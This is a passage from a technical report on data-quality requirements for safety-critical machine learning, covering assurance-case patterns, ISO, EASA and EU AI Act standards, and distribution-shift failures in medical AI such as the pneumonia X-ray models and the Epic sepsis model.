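A dataset weighted by risk no longer reflects how often conditions occur on the road, though, so developers have to correct for the weighting before using the dataset to estimate an overall miss rate. They also need information that the images may not contain, because two photographs of a stop sign can look the same even though one junction has a car an hour and the other has lorries at 100 km/h. Extra images also won't reduce errors much if the main problem is that the camera can't resolve a distant sign.

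Salay and Czarnecki derive the requirements by applying ISO 26262's methods for choosing test cases to the whole dataset. One method is boundary value analysis. If the detector must find signs within 80 metres, developers would collect images at 79, 80 and 81 metres. This works for anything measurable, such as distance or the fraction of a sign that is hidden. The boundary between a badly damaged stop sign and scrap metal is much harder to find because it can't be defined by a number.

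### What patterns and prompts each let through

A pattern such as AMLAS's sets the structure of the argument, while UL 4600's prompts set the topics it covers. A team can follow a pattern and produce a well-formed argument with almost no support. In the UK road-sign example, the claim that the images resemble those from the car's own camera is based on a statement that the two cameras have "comparable" performance. Every box in the diagram is filled, so a reviewer who checks only the structure will find nothing wrong.

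Prompts make the opposite mistake easy, because a team can write a sensible paragraph on every prompt and attach a report to each without ever explaining how the reports together show that the detector is safe. In a pattern, that gap would be immediately visible as a claim with no support.

Developers have good reason to use both methods, since each exposes the other's typical error. They could build the data argument from the AMLAS pattern, then use UL 4600's prompts and Adelard's defeaters to challenge G3.2, the claim that the data requirements are sufficient. That claim most needs outside ideas, because the people who wrote the requirements are unlikely to notice what they left out.

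### Why the measures are enough

*Using Complementary Risk Acceptance Criteria to Structure Assurance Cases for Safety-Critical AI Components* (Kläs, Adler and colleagues, 2021) makes a more basic criticism, that existing patterns help developers organise their safety measures but give little guidance on explaining why those measures are sufficient in a particular case. The AMLAS example fits this criticism well because it has requirements for the camera, the labels and the combinations of weather, but no explanation of why a detector built to those requirements would be safe enough.

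They respond by starting the argument from two criteria for acceptable risk. One is a quantitative target, such as a maximum failure rate. The other is that the risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, meaning developers keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost far more than its benefit justifies.

Suppose the target for the stop-sign detector is at most one missed sign in 100,000, and in tests it misses one in 150,000. The detector meets the target, but if developers could halve the misses by spending a week driving to collect another 5,000 foggy images, they haven't reduced the risk as far as is practicable and should collect them. A detector that misses one sign in 1,000 might be impossible to improve at reasonable cost, so it would satisfy the practicability criterion and still be far too dangerous to use. Together, the two criteria give developers a reason to stop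 collecting data, which the patterns and prompts don't provide.

Checking the quantitative target depends heavily on the test data, because a failure rate measured on poor data can be badly wrong. In *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) use the quality of test data as their example of how to build such an argument. They observe that data scientists usually produce the evidence about an ML component but seldom know the tools that safety engineers use. Their framework therefore puts the argument in Jupyter notebooks, which combine text with runnable code.

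Unlike a written report, a notebook can be rerun when the test set changes. If somebody adds 3,000 images, for example, the team can check at once whether a claim about the number of foggy images still holds. The code can compare that number with a threshold, but somebody still has to choose and defend the threshold.

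## What data quality standards require and measure

Several standards define data quality measures that a team could use. The most detailed set is in ISO/IEC 5259, a series on data quality for analytics and machine learning from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Part 1 explains the vocabulary and Part 2 defines the measures. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality in an organisation, Part 4 describes the data quality process, including how to label data, and Part 5 covers oversight by senior management.

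Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), builds on an older data quality model for software, ISO/IEC 25012. It adds characteristics that matter more when a program learns from the data, such as diversity, relevance, representativeness and similarity. The series defines data quality as a characteristic indicating that the data "fulfill the organization's data requirements for a specific context" (quoted in Reis, Henle and colleagues, *From Big Data to Fast Data*, 2026). Under this definition, an organisation with undemanding requirements can have high-quality data.

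### Four measures on ten images

*Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026) explains that most of the measures have the form X = A/B, where B is the number of items to which a requirement applies and A is the number of those items that meet it. The ten images below, invented for the stop-sign detector, show how the measures work.

| Image | True sign | Recorded label | Light | Weather |
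|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stop | stop | day | dry |
| 2 | stop | stop | day | dry |
| 3 | stop | stop | day | rain |
| 4 | stop | give way | day | dry |
| 5 | stop | stpo | day | dry |
| 6 | give way | give way | day | dry |
| 7 | give way | give way | day | (empty) |
| 8 | stop | stop | day | dry |
| 9 | stop | stop | night | dry |
| 10 | stop | stop | day | rain |

**Accuracy.** Syntactic accuracy is the share of values that are permissible, whether or not they are true. Nine of the ten labels are names of real signs, so the score is 9/10 = 0.9. Semantic accuracy is the share of values that are true. Image 4's label is permissible but wrong, so this score is 8/10 = 0.8. Calculating it requires the "True sign" column, which developers don't normally have.

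**Completeness.** Value completeness is the share of cells that contain a value. The three recorded columns have 30 cells and one is empty, so value completeness is 29/30, or about 0.97. Record completeness is the share of rows with no empty cells, which here is 9/10, or 0.9.

**Balance.** Part 2's balance measures are for images and compare properties such as brightness, resolution and bounding-box size. For a list of labels, a simple substitute is the size of the smallest class divided by that of the largest. The recorded labels include three give-way signs and six stop signs, so the ratio is 3/6 = 0.5. Correcting the two faulty labels lowers it to 2/8 = 0.25, so the errors made the dataset look twice as balanced as it was.

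**Representativeness.** Part 2 has a representativeness ratio, but a common alternative is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two distributions directly. If P(x) is the share of condition x in operation and Q(x) is its share in the dataset, the divergence is the sum over all conditions of

P(x) × ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and increases as they differ more. Suppose the car meets 30% of its stop signs at night, but only 10% of the images were taken at night. The divergence is then 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.154.

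In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) suggest rating such scores as excellent below 0.05, good from 0.05 to 0.15, moderate from 0.15 to 0.30, poor from 0.30 to 0.50 and a fail above that. The ten images are therefore moderate. If the car meets only 20% of its signs at night, the same images score 0.044, which is excellent, even though the set still has only half the night images it should. Stefani and colleagues present the ranges as engineering guidance, not regulatory limits, and this example suggests that developers shouldn't use them to judge how well a dataset covers a dangerous condition.

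### Which measures a computer can calculate

An October 2026 study by Jung and colleagues examines why people seldom use the ISO measures in practice. They found that the standards leave out a necessary step. For example, the formula for syntactic accuracy counts the accurate values, but the standard gives no method for deciding whether a value is accurate.

Jung and colleagues sorted the measures in ISO/IEC 5259 and an earlier standard, ISO/IEC 25024, by what a program needs to calculate them. Some require only the data itself, including the balance measures for images and most of the completeness measures. Others, including all the accuracy measures and those for relevance and similarity, also require clean reference data or a setting chosen by an expert. The rest, such as the representativeness ratio, depend on human judgement, so Jung and colleagues consider them impossible to automate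 at present.

The data quality measures that matter most to a safety case are seldom the easiest to calculate. A program can count empty cells, but someone has to study the roads to find out whether the images resemble what the car will encounter.

Jung and colleagues then wrote a software library with 20 of the measures. Seven work on the data alone, and the other thirteen can learn their settings from reference data. To test the library, they introduced errors into a table of hospital data, altering up to half the values in each affected column. When they replaced values with others from the same column, the equivalent of labelling a stop sign "give way", the syntactic accuracy score fell by only 0.004, because every substituted value already appeared in the reference data. A semantic measure that used a large language model to judge each value fell by 0.567, slightly more than the share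 of values altered.

The language model is too slow for large tables. At about 30 milliseconds per request, it would need roughly two weeks to check a table of 41 million taxi trips, while the other timed measures each took less than two minutes. For images, the equivalent of this check is usually a person looking at the picture again.

Some of the scores were misleading. Dividing numbers by 100, as a mistake with units might, left them inside the permitted range, so the range check missed the error. One consistency measure rose as the data got worse, because it counts unique values and every typing error creates a new one. In a second experiment, on synthetic patient records for predicting falls, record completeness was zero before anyone introduced an error, since every row had at least one empty cell. But a model trained on clean records from the same set ranked patients fairly well, scoring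 0.879 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so requiring complete records would have ruled out a usable dataset.

Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a measure that learns from reference data is limited by what that data leaves out. If the reference images for the stop-sign detector came only from Germany, the program would treat a valid label on a British image as an error.

### Aviation's objectives for data

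The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more specific about what the data must cover. Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, applies to systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It sets objectives for developers and lists "anticipated means of compliance", which are methods that EASA expects to accept as proof.

Stefani and colleagues trace the objectives for datasets. Under Objective DA-04, developers write down the quality requirements for their training, validation and test data, including completeness, representativeness and a traceable origin. Means of compliance DM-07-2 covers representativeness, which here means the data follow the distribution prescribed for the component's inputs, and DM-07-5 covers independence between the datasets. Under DM-08, developers verify that the test data cover the whole ODD with the necessary completeness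 and representativeness. Completeness here concerns combinations of operating conditions, and researchers have proposed several ways to count them.

The two properties in DM-08 can conflict. Suppose a landing aid has to recognise runways in camera images, and one approach in 10,000 takes place in heavy rain with the sun low ahead. A representative test set of 10,000 images would have about one such image, far too few to measure how well the landing aid performs in those conditions. Adding 99 more would distort the proportions, as weighting a dataset by risk does, and collecting 100 while keeping the proportions would take about a million images. A solution that needs fewer images is to keep a representative set for estimating the overall error rate and a separate set for the rare conditions, and to explain in the safety case which claim each set supports.

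EASA sets no numerical threshold for representativeness, but DM-07-2 names statistical tests that developers could use. One is the chi-squared test, which adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. Stefani and colleagues found this test unsuitable for large datasets. If 20% of images should show night and 21% do, the chi-squared value is 0.6 for 1,000 images and 62.5 for 100,000. The usual limit is 3.84, so the larger dataset fails even though both datasets have the same proportions. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.0003 in both cases.

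None of this is settled law. EASA made its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The consultation was to last three months. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to build the general framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A presentation hosted by ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, schedules a third issue of the concept paper for between 2024 and 2027. In August 2026, Stefani and colleagues were still working from the concept paper and its anticipated means of compliance.

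Industry has been writing its own standard in parallel. In 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, began work on a standard for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. It is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September of that year. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the committee, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. As of early October 2026 there is no confirmation that the standard has been published, so developers who cite it should state which draft they used. EUROCAE aims to publish a supporting report in June 2027, along with another on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

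### ISO/PAS 8800 and the road vehicle

Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, found that automotive standards lagged behind general AI standards in recognising how much a system's behaviour depends on its data. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 the month after the paper appeared.

Abbaspour and colleagues list nine dataset properties from ISO/PAS 8800: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Independence means information doesn't leak from one dataset into another. A team would violate it by putting consecutive frames of one video into both the training and test sets, or by filming both sets in the same streets and weather. According to Reis and colleagues, the standard also covers three ways a dataset can become unsuitable: it can age as new kinds of vehicle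 appear on the road, it can be reused with a different sensor, or it can be biased because it lacks variety.

One requirement that Abbaspour and colleagues derive, DSR 02, is that the training and validation datasets contain at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. They test the rule on seven imaginary datasets. A dataset of 11,000 images, all annotated, passes, and one of 9,000, all annotated, fails. Another with 11,000 images fails because only 9,500 are annotated.

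DSR 02 has the advantage of being easy to check, but 10,000 annotated images of the same street at noon would pass. Although Abbaspour and colleagues expect reviewers to confirm that 10,000 images are enough for the ODD, they don't make that judgement part of the pass criterion, and they give no calculation to support the number.

Developers may also choose different properties. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the standard to the UK road-sign detector, with about 52,000 German images in 43 classes. Hawkins uses AMLAS's four properties rather than the nine. The standard allows this because it requires developers to identify the properties that affect safety. It also requires a safety analysis of the dataset's shortcomings and a trace from each dataset requirement to the AI safety requirements. Abbaspour and colleagues have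 reviewers check that trace for DSR 02.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Data quality will also be a legal duty for high-risk AI systems under Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act. Their training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete, given each system's intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, and developers must take account of the place and setting in which it will work.

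The first of these duties were due to apply in August 2026. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 10 doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft. The Act leaves them to their own safety rules, but legislators must take the Act's requirements into account when they write new ones. In aviation, EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as its response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Future vehicle regulations may therefore apply the wording of Article 10 to the stop-sign detector.

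### One word, several meanings

Article 10 requires data to be "complete", a word that needs a definition because completeness can be measured in different ways. The ten images have a value completeness of 0.97, and filling in the weather for image 7 would raise it to 1. The dataset would still have no image of a stop sign at night in rain. If the relevant conditions are day and night, each in dry weather and in rain, the dataset covers three of the four combinations. If fog also matters, it covers three of six. A team could then truthfully report 100% completeness under ISO/IEC 5259 for data that are only 50% complete in AMLAS's sense.

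According to Abbaspour and colleagues, completeness in ISO/PAS 8800 means both that all required data elements are present and that they cover the input space, including critical scenarios. A single completeness score would not show which of the two is lacking.

| Term | AMLAS | ISO/IEC 5259 | EASA | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All operating conditions that matter are present | Expected values and records are present | Combinations of conditions in the ODD are present | Both: no missing elements, and the input space is covered |
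| Representativeness | Mostly part of relevance | The data reflect the target population | The data follow the prescribed distribution | One of the nine properties, separate from completeness |
| Relevance | The data match the place, equipment and population of use | The data suit the task | The data support the intended use | Not one of the nine; a change of sensor counts as a reuse problem |
| Accuracy | Values and labels are correct | Values are permissible (syntactic) or true (semantic) | One of the quality requirements that developers write down | One of the nine, separate from correctness |
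| Balance | Each class has enough examples for the task | How evenly classes or attributes are spread | No separate property; the prescribed distribution sets the proportions | Not one of the nine; imbalance is a source of bias |
| Independence | Developers never see the verification data | A measure of independence between samples, under similarity | Separate sampling for each dataset | No information leaks between datasets |

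British engineers may also meet the vocabulary of SCSC's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026), a major rewrite in three volumes that covers all safety-related data, from railway layouts to training images. It defines completeness as having "nothing missing or lost". Its main table defines integrity as being "correct, true and unaltered", and accuracy as having enough detail for the intended use, which most people would call precision. The glossary in the same volume defines accuracy as closeness to the true value, so two engineers could both follow the guidance and still disagree about whether a dataset is accurate.

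The simplest remedy is to write the definition into the claim. For example, "the test data contain at least 200 images of each combination on list C1" means the same under every standard, unlike "the test data are complete".

### Who chooses the requirement

These standards all measure data against requirements that the developer has chosen. The accuracy ratio is calculated the same way whether the target is 0.9 or 0.999, but in a set of 10,000 images, a target of 0.9 allows 1,000 wrong labels and 0.999 allows 10. ISO/IEC 5259 doesn't specify which target to choose. Similarly, the AI Act requires data to be "sufficiently representative" but doesn't specify how representative is sufficient.

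One quality threshold for all datasets would be too strict for some and dangerously lax for others, which is a good reason for standards not to set one. A wrong label on a stop sign, for example, can have very different consequences from one on a sign for a picnic area. SCSC similarly notes that data can be timely for one use and too old for another. But the lack of a common threshold leaves open claim G3.2 in AMLAS, that the requirements themselves are sufficient, and no score can settle that claim.

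Stefani and colleagues offer some practical guidance on one part of the choice, the distribution that the data should follow. They tell developers to base it on, in order of preference, real-world data, representative simulations, a physically reasonable assumption, or expert opinion or existing standards. If none is available, developers must mark the distribution as undefined and investigate further. Developers also record whichever source they use and their reasons.

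That record matters more to an assessor than the score does, because a developer who had only guessed that the car encounters 20% of its stop signs at night would still report the ten images as "excellent".

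## Relevance: whether the data match the place of use

Relevance is the match between the data and the place of use, whereas representativeness concerns the proportions of different kinds of cases in the data. If developers of a pneumonia detector take chest X-rays from the hospital that will use it, but pick mostly pneumonia cases, their data are relevant but unrepresentative. If they instead use X-rays from another hospital with the same share of pneumonia and the same mix of ages, but a different make of scanner, the proportions are right but the data may be irrelevant. Resampling can repair the first dataset, but the second needs new images or a good argument that the scanner makes no difference.

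Medicine has some of the best evidence on relevance, because developers often build a model at one hospital and offer it to others, where researchers can check its predictions against patients' records.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a model and the inputs the model receives in use. In the formulas below, x is again an input and y is its correct answer, "dev" stands for the development data, and "use" stands for the place of use. P(y | x) is the probability of the answer y given the input x.

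```
Input shift             P_dev(x) ≠ P_use(x)    but  P_dev(y | x) = P_use(y | x)
Class-frequency shift   P_dev(y) ≠ P_use(y)    but  P_dev(x | y) = P_use(x | y)
Concept shift           P_dev(y | x) ≠ P_use(y | x)
```

Input shift is a change in the mix of images a model receives that leaves the correct reading of any given image unchanged. For example, a hospital that X-rays very sick patients in bed with a portable machine gets different images from a clinic whose patients walk to the scanner, though a radiologist would read any given image the same way at either. Developers can detect this shift by comparing the images, without new labels.

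Under class-frequency shift, the disease looks the same but is more or less common. Suppose 34.2% of X-rays show pneumonia at one hospital and 1.2% at another, and a model correctly gives one X-ray a 50% probability at the first. The odds there are 1 to 1. To get the odds at the second hospital, multiply by the ratio of the two hospitals' overall odds:

1 × (0.012 / 0.988) / (0.342 / 0.658) ≈ 0.023

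The same X-ray therefore has about a 2% chance of showing pneumonia at the second hospital, and a doctor there who trusted the 50% figure would treat many healthy people.

Developers can sometimes estimate the new frequency without labels. If a model flags 80% of patients with a disease and 10% of those without it, and it flags 17% of all patients at the new site, then the disease rate p there satisfies 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.17, so p is 10%. But this assumes that the disease looks the same at both sites. A new scanner could raise the number of flags too, and without labels developers can't tell whether the scanner or a higher disease rate is responsible.

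Concept shift means that the same input has a different correct answer. It can occur without any change in the inputs, and then only new labels can reveal it. For example, hospitals and researchers define sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in several ways. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) scores one model against three definitions on 198,494 hospital visits and stays. The score is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

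| Definition | Main use | Share of patients with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The inputs and the model's scores were identical in all three rows, so a hospital could not have detected the difference by comparing inputs.

### When models moved between hospitals

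In the late 2010s, researchers usually tested medical image models on new patients from the hospitals that had supplied the training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) believed their paper, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, was the first to check whether deep learning models for radiology also work at other hospitals. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained pneumonia models on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing.

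| Training data | AUC on new patients from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

The 0.931 is the highest score in the table and also the most misleading. When Zech and colleagues tested the combined model on each hospital's patients separately, it scored 0.733 at NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai, about the same as the models trained at one hospital. The higher score came from mixing patients from hospitals with very different pneumonia rates. Mount Sinai's rate was 34.2% and NIH's was 1.2%, the figures used in the example above, so a model can do well on a mixed test set by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

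Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image helped, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

They then varied the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals' training data, holding everything else as constant as they could. With a rate of 5% at both Mount Sinai and NIH, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. Changing the rates to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH raised the score on new patients from those hospitals to 0.899 but lowered the Indiana score to 0.641.

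A suitable relevance requirement would have been that every hospital in the development data has the same pneumonia rate, and that the test includes a hospital absent from training. Anyone who had seen a table of the rates could have written it. But the rates also differed between departments within Mount Sinai, where 41.1% of portable X-rays from the wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department. A network could tell the two departments apart perfectly. Zech and colleagues found out only later, when they looked through the images by hand, that the departments used different makes of scanner and that one department's images were stored with black and white reversed. A requirement written for hospitals would have missed these differences between departments, and nobody had a reason to write one for departments.

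The Epic Sepsis Model failed mainly because of its labels. Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals, released the model, its first for sepsis, in 2018, and hundreds of those hospitals used it. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Healthcare IT News) reports that Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

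In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had timed onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which is of little help to a doctor who has not yet recognised it. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides differed over the definition. The drop from Epic's figures to 0.63 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks about the effect of moving the model between hospitals, because some of the drop comes from the change in definition.

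The missing requirement was that labels in the development data use the same definition and onset time that hospitals will use to judge the model. Epic could have written that requirement in advance, since Singh says the problem with billing codes was well recognised. Meeting the requirement would have been harder, because a company with hundreds of customers can't satisfy three competing definitions with one set of labels.

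Google tested a system in Thailand for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. Developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor ones. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw nothing wrong. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, says the team changed the protocol so that eye specialists first reviewed such images alongside the patient's records.

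The model reached an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease in the parallel clinical study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*. But a clinic can't tell from that figure how many of its patients will have to travel because a photograph was too dark. Unusable photographs are also a problem outside Thailand. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* describes research at Temple University in Philadelphia, in which photographs from nine primary care sites were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics.

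The requirement here would have been that clinic staff take the development images with their own cameras, in the rooms where they screen patients. A developer could probably have written it only after a morning at one of the clinics. Hawkins and colleagues included a similar case in AMLAS a year later. If non-medical staff collect images away from the hospital, developers have to argue that neither the setting nor the staff's experience affects the images. No data requirement would have covered everything that went wrong, because the system also needed to upload each image, and staff at one clinic with a slow connection could screen only ten patients in two hours.

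### Whether the gap persists

These failures are now at least five years old, and the models have improved. In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital system can adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. The first version scored AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84, and the second from 0.82 to 0.92. All four systems used the Sepsis-3 definition, so differences in definition can't explain the spread, as they might have in earlier studies of the first version. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that AUCs in those earlier studies ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

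| Health system | AUC, second version | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The gap has narrowed but hasn't closed. In practice, the thresholds matter more than the AUCs because a hospital has to choose a threshold. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and the screen would show no sign of a problem. All four health systems had adjusted the model before using it, so it is also unclear how much of the improvement would remain without local adjustment.

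Differences between patients probably explain part of the remaining variation. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict when it begins in hospital than when patients arrive with it, and Michigan and Oregon had more cases that began in hospital. Dutta and colleagues' results also suggest that the mix of patients affects performance. Their overall AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.89, but it was 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of their encounters were with people who went home from the emergency department, most of whom are easy to rank below someone with sepsis. A hospital could therefore get a higher AUC from the same model by seeing more patients with minor injuries.

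Some models perform well at sites other than the one where they were first used. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (2025) describes how researchers tested Sepsis Watch, a deep learning system that Duke University Hospital had introduced, on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of another health system. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* (2026), a review of sepsis treatment, calls Sepsis Watch's performance across health systems strong but says such results remain uncommon.

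Results in retinal screening are similarly mixed. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537 of the more than 600,000 patients Google's algorithm had screened. For severe disease, its sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it caught) was 97.0% and its specificity (the share of other patients it correctly cleared) was 96.4%. In the same year, *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* compared several algorithms in India and found sensitivities from 59.7% to 97.7% and specificities from 14% to 96%. A buyer can't infer from one product's success in a clinic that another will work there.

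### Evidence for a relevance claim

The easiest evidence to gather is a comparison of metadata, the recorded facts about a dataset such as scanner makes, patients' ages and the share with each diagnosis. Hawkins and colleagues expect developers who use American hospital data for a British system to state how demographics, policies and equipment differ and how much these differences affect the data's validity. Such a comparison would have exposed the difference in pneumonia rates before anyone trained a model. But it covers only what somebody recorded, and similar metadata don't guarantee similar images. NIH and Indiana had nearly the same pneumonia rate (1.2% and 1.0%) and similar average ages (47 and 50), yet Zech and colleagues' network still correctly identified the source of 95.6% of Indiana's images and nearly all of NIH's.

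Developers can run the same kind of test deliberately. They mix their own images with an equal number from the new site, train a classifier to predict which source each image came from, and test it on images not used in training. Accuracy near 50% means the classifier found no difference. The method doesn't require diagnoses, and it can detect differences that nobody thought to record.

The classifier's results are hard to interpret, however. It may succeed by finding a harmless difference between the hospitals. The NIH pneumonia model did about as well in Indiana as at NIH, even though the images were easy to tell apart. Failure may only mean that the classifier is poor, and even a perfect one can't detect concept shift, because it isn't given the diagnoses. I expect it to succeed for almost any two hospitals, which makes it a bad pass/fail test. It is more useful for finding differences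 to investigate. If it identifies the hospital from the metal tokens, developers can crop them out, train the classifier again and see what other differences it finds.

Developers can measure performance at a new site directly by keeping every image from at least one hospital out of training and testing on those images. A random split would instead put images from each hospital in both the training and test sets. In the pneumonia experiment, the combined model's score fell from 0.931 to 0.815 when it was tested at a held-out site. The held-out site needs enough cases for the result to be informative. Indiana, the site used here, had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 score ran from 0.745 to 0.885. The Mount Sinai model's apparent drop at Indiana, from 0.802 to 0.756, could be due to chance or a real and serious loss.

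A precise result from one hospital applies only to that hospital. For a claim about hospitals in general, the sample size is the number of hospitals, however many patients each one has. Suppose a model passes at four hospitals picked at random. If it would fail at 53% of all hospitals, it would still pass at all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴), so four passes can't rule out a failure rate that high. Ruling out a 10% failure rate with the same confidence takes 29 passes in a row. Real test sites also tend to be hospitals with research departments, which makes them a poor guide to the rest.

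Local validation means testing the model at the hospital that intends to use it, on that hospital's patients, before anyone acts on its output. Dutta and colleagues did this at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. They trained Epic's second model on about 250,000 local encounters from 2023, then ran it on patients for almost six months in 2024 without showing clinicians the scores. Hiding the scores matters because doctors who see alerts may order more antibiotics and blood cultures, which are part of how Sepsis-3 identifies a case, so the alerts can help create the labels that make them look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their 2026 study, which began after the model was in use.

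A local test can't determine which definition of sepsis is right, and it describes the hospital only as it was during the test. If the hospital buys new scanners the following year, only monitoring after deployment will detect their effect.

### Whether local validation makes the general claim unnecessary

If every hospital tests the model on its own patients, a developer could reasonably question the need to argue that the original data were relevant. Testing the model directly gives better evidence than an argument about scanners. It also catches differences that nobody predicted, which written requirements handled worst in the cases above.

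A small test can reveal a large failure. The first Epic model caught about a third of sepsis cases at Michigan. If a hospital tested a model with that detection rate on 30 sepsis patients, the chance of it catching 20 or more would be below 1 in 1,000. At Michigan's sepsis rate, finding 30 cases takes about 450 hospital stays. Many hospitals could have avoided trouble by reviewing that many stays before buying the model.

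Precise answers cost far more. To measure a sensitivity of around 80% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

patients who have the disease. At Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate that means labelling about 720 X-rays, and at Indiana's about 24,000. Small hospitals may have to wait a long time for enough cases. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months under Sepsis-3, so they would need over a year to reach 246 even if they pooled their patients. Under the Adult Sepsis Event definition they had 31 cases, and would need more than three and a half years.

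Hospitals can reduce the work by having a program label patients from their records. Dutta and colleagues did this and checked the program by reviewing 35 records by hand. This makes a study of 198,494 encounters practical, but the labels are only as good as the definition the program uses. Local adjustment requires more data, because the hospital needs one set of past patients to adjust the model and another to test it.

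The reply also assumes that hospitals validate sepsis prediction tools, but Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt them without doing so. More than 100 organisations were still using Epic's first model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results.

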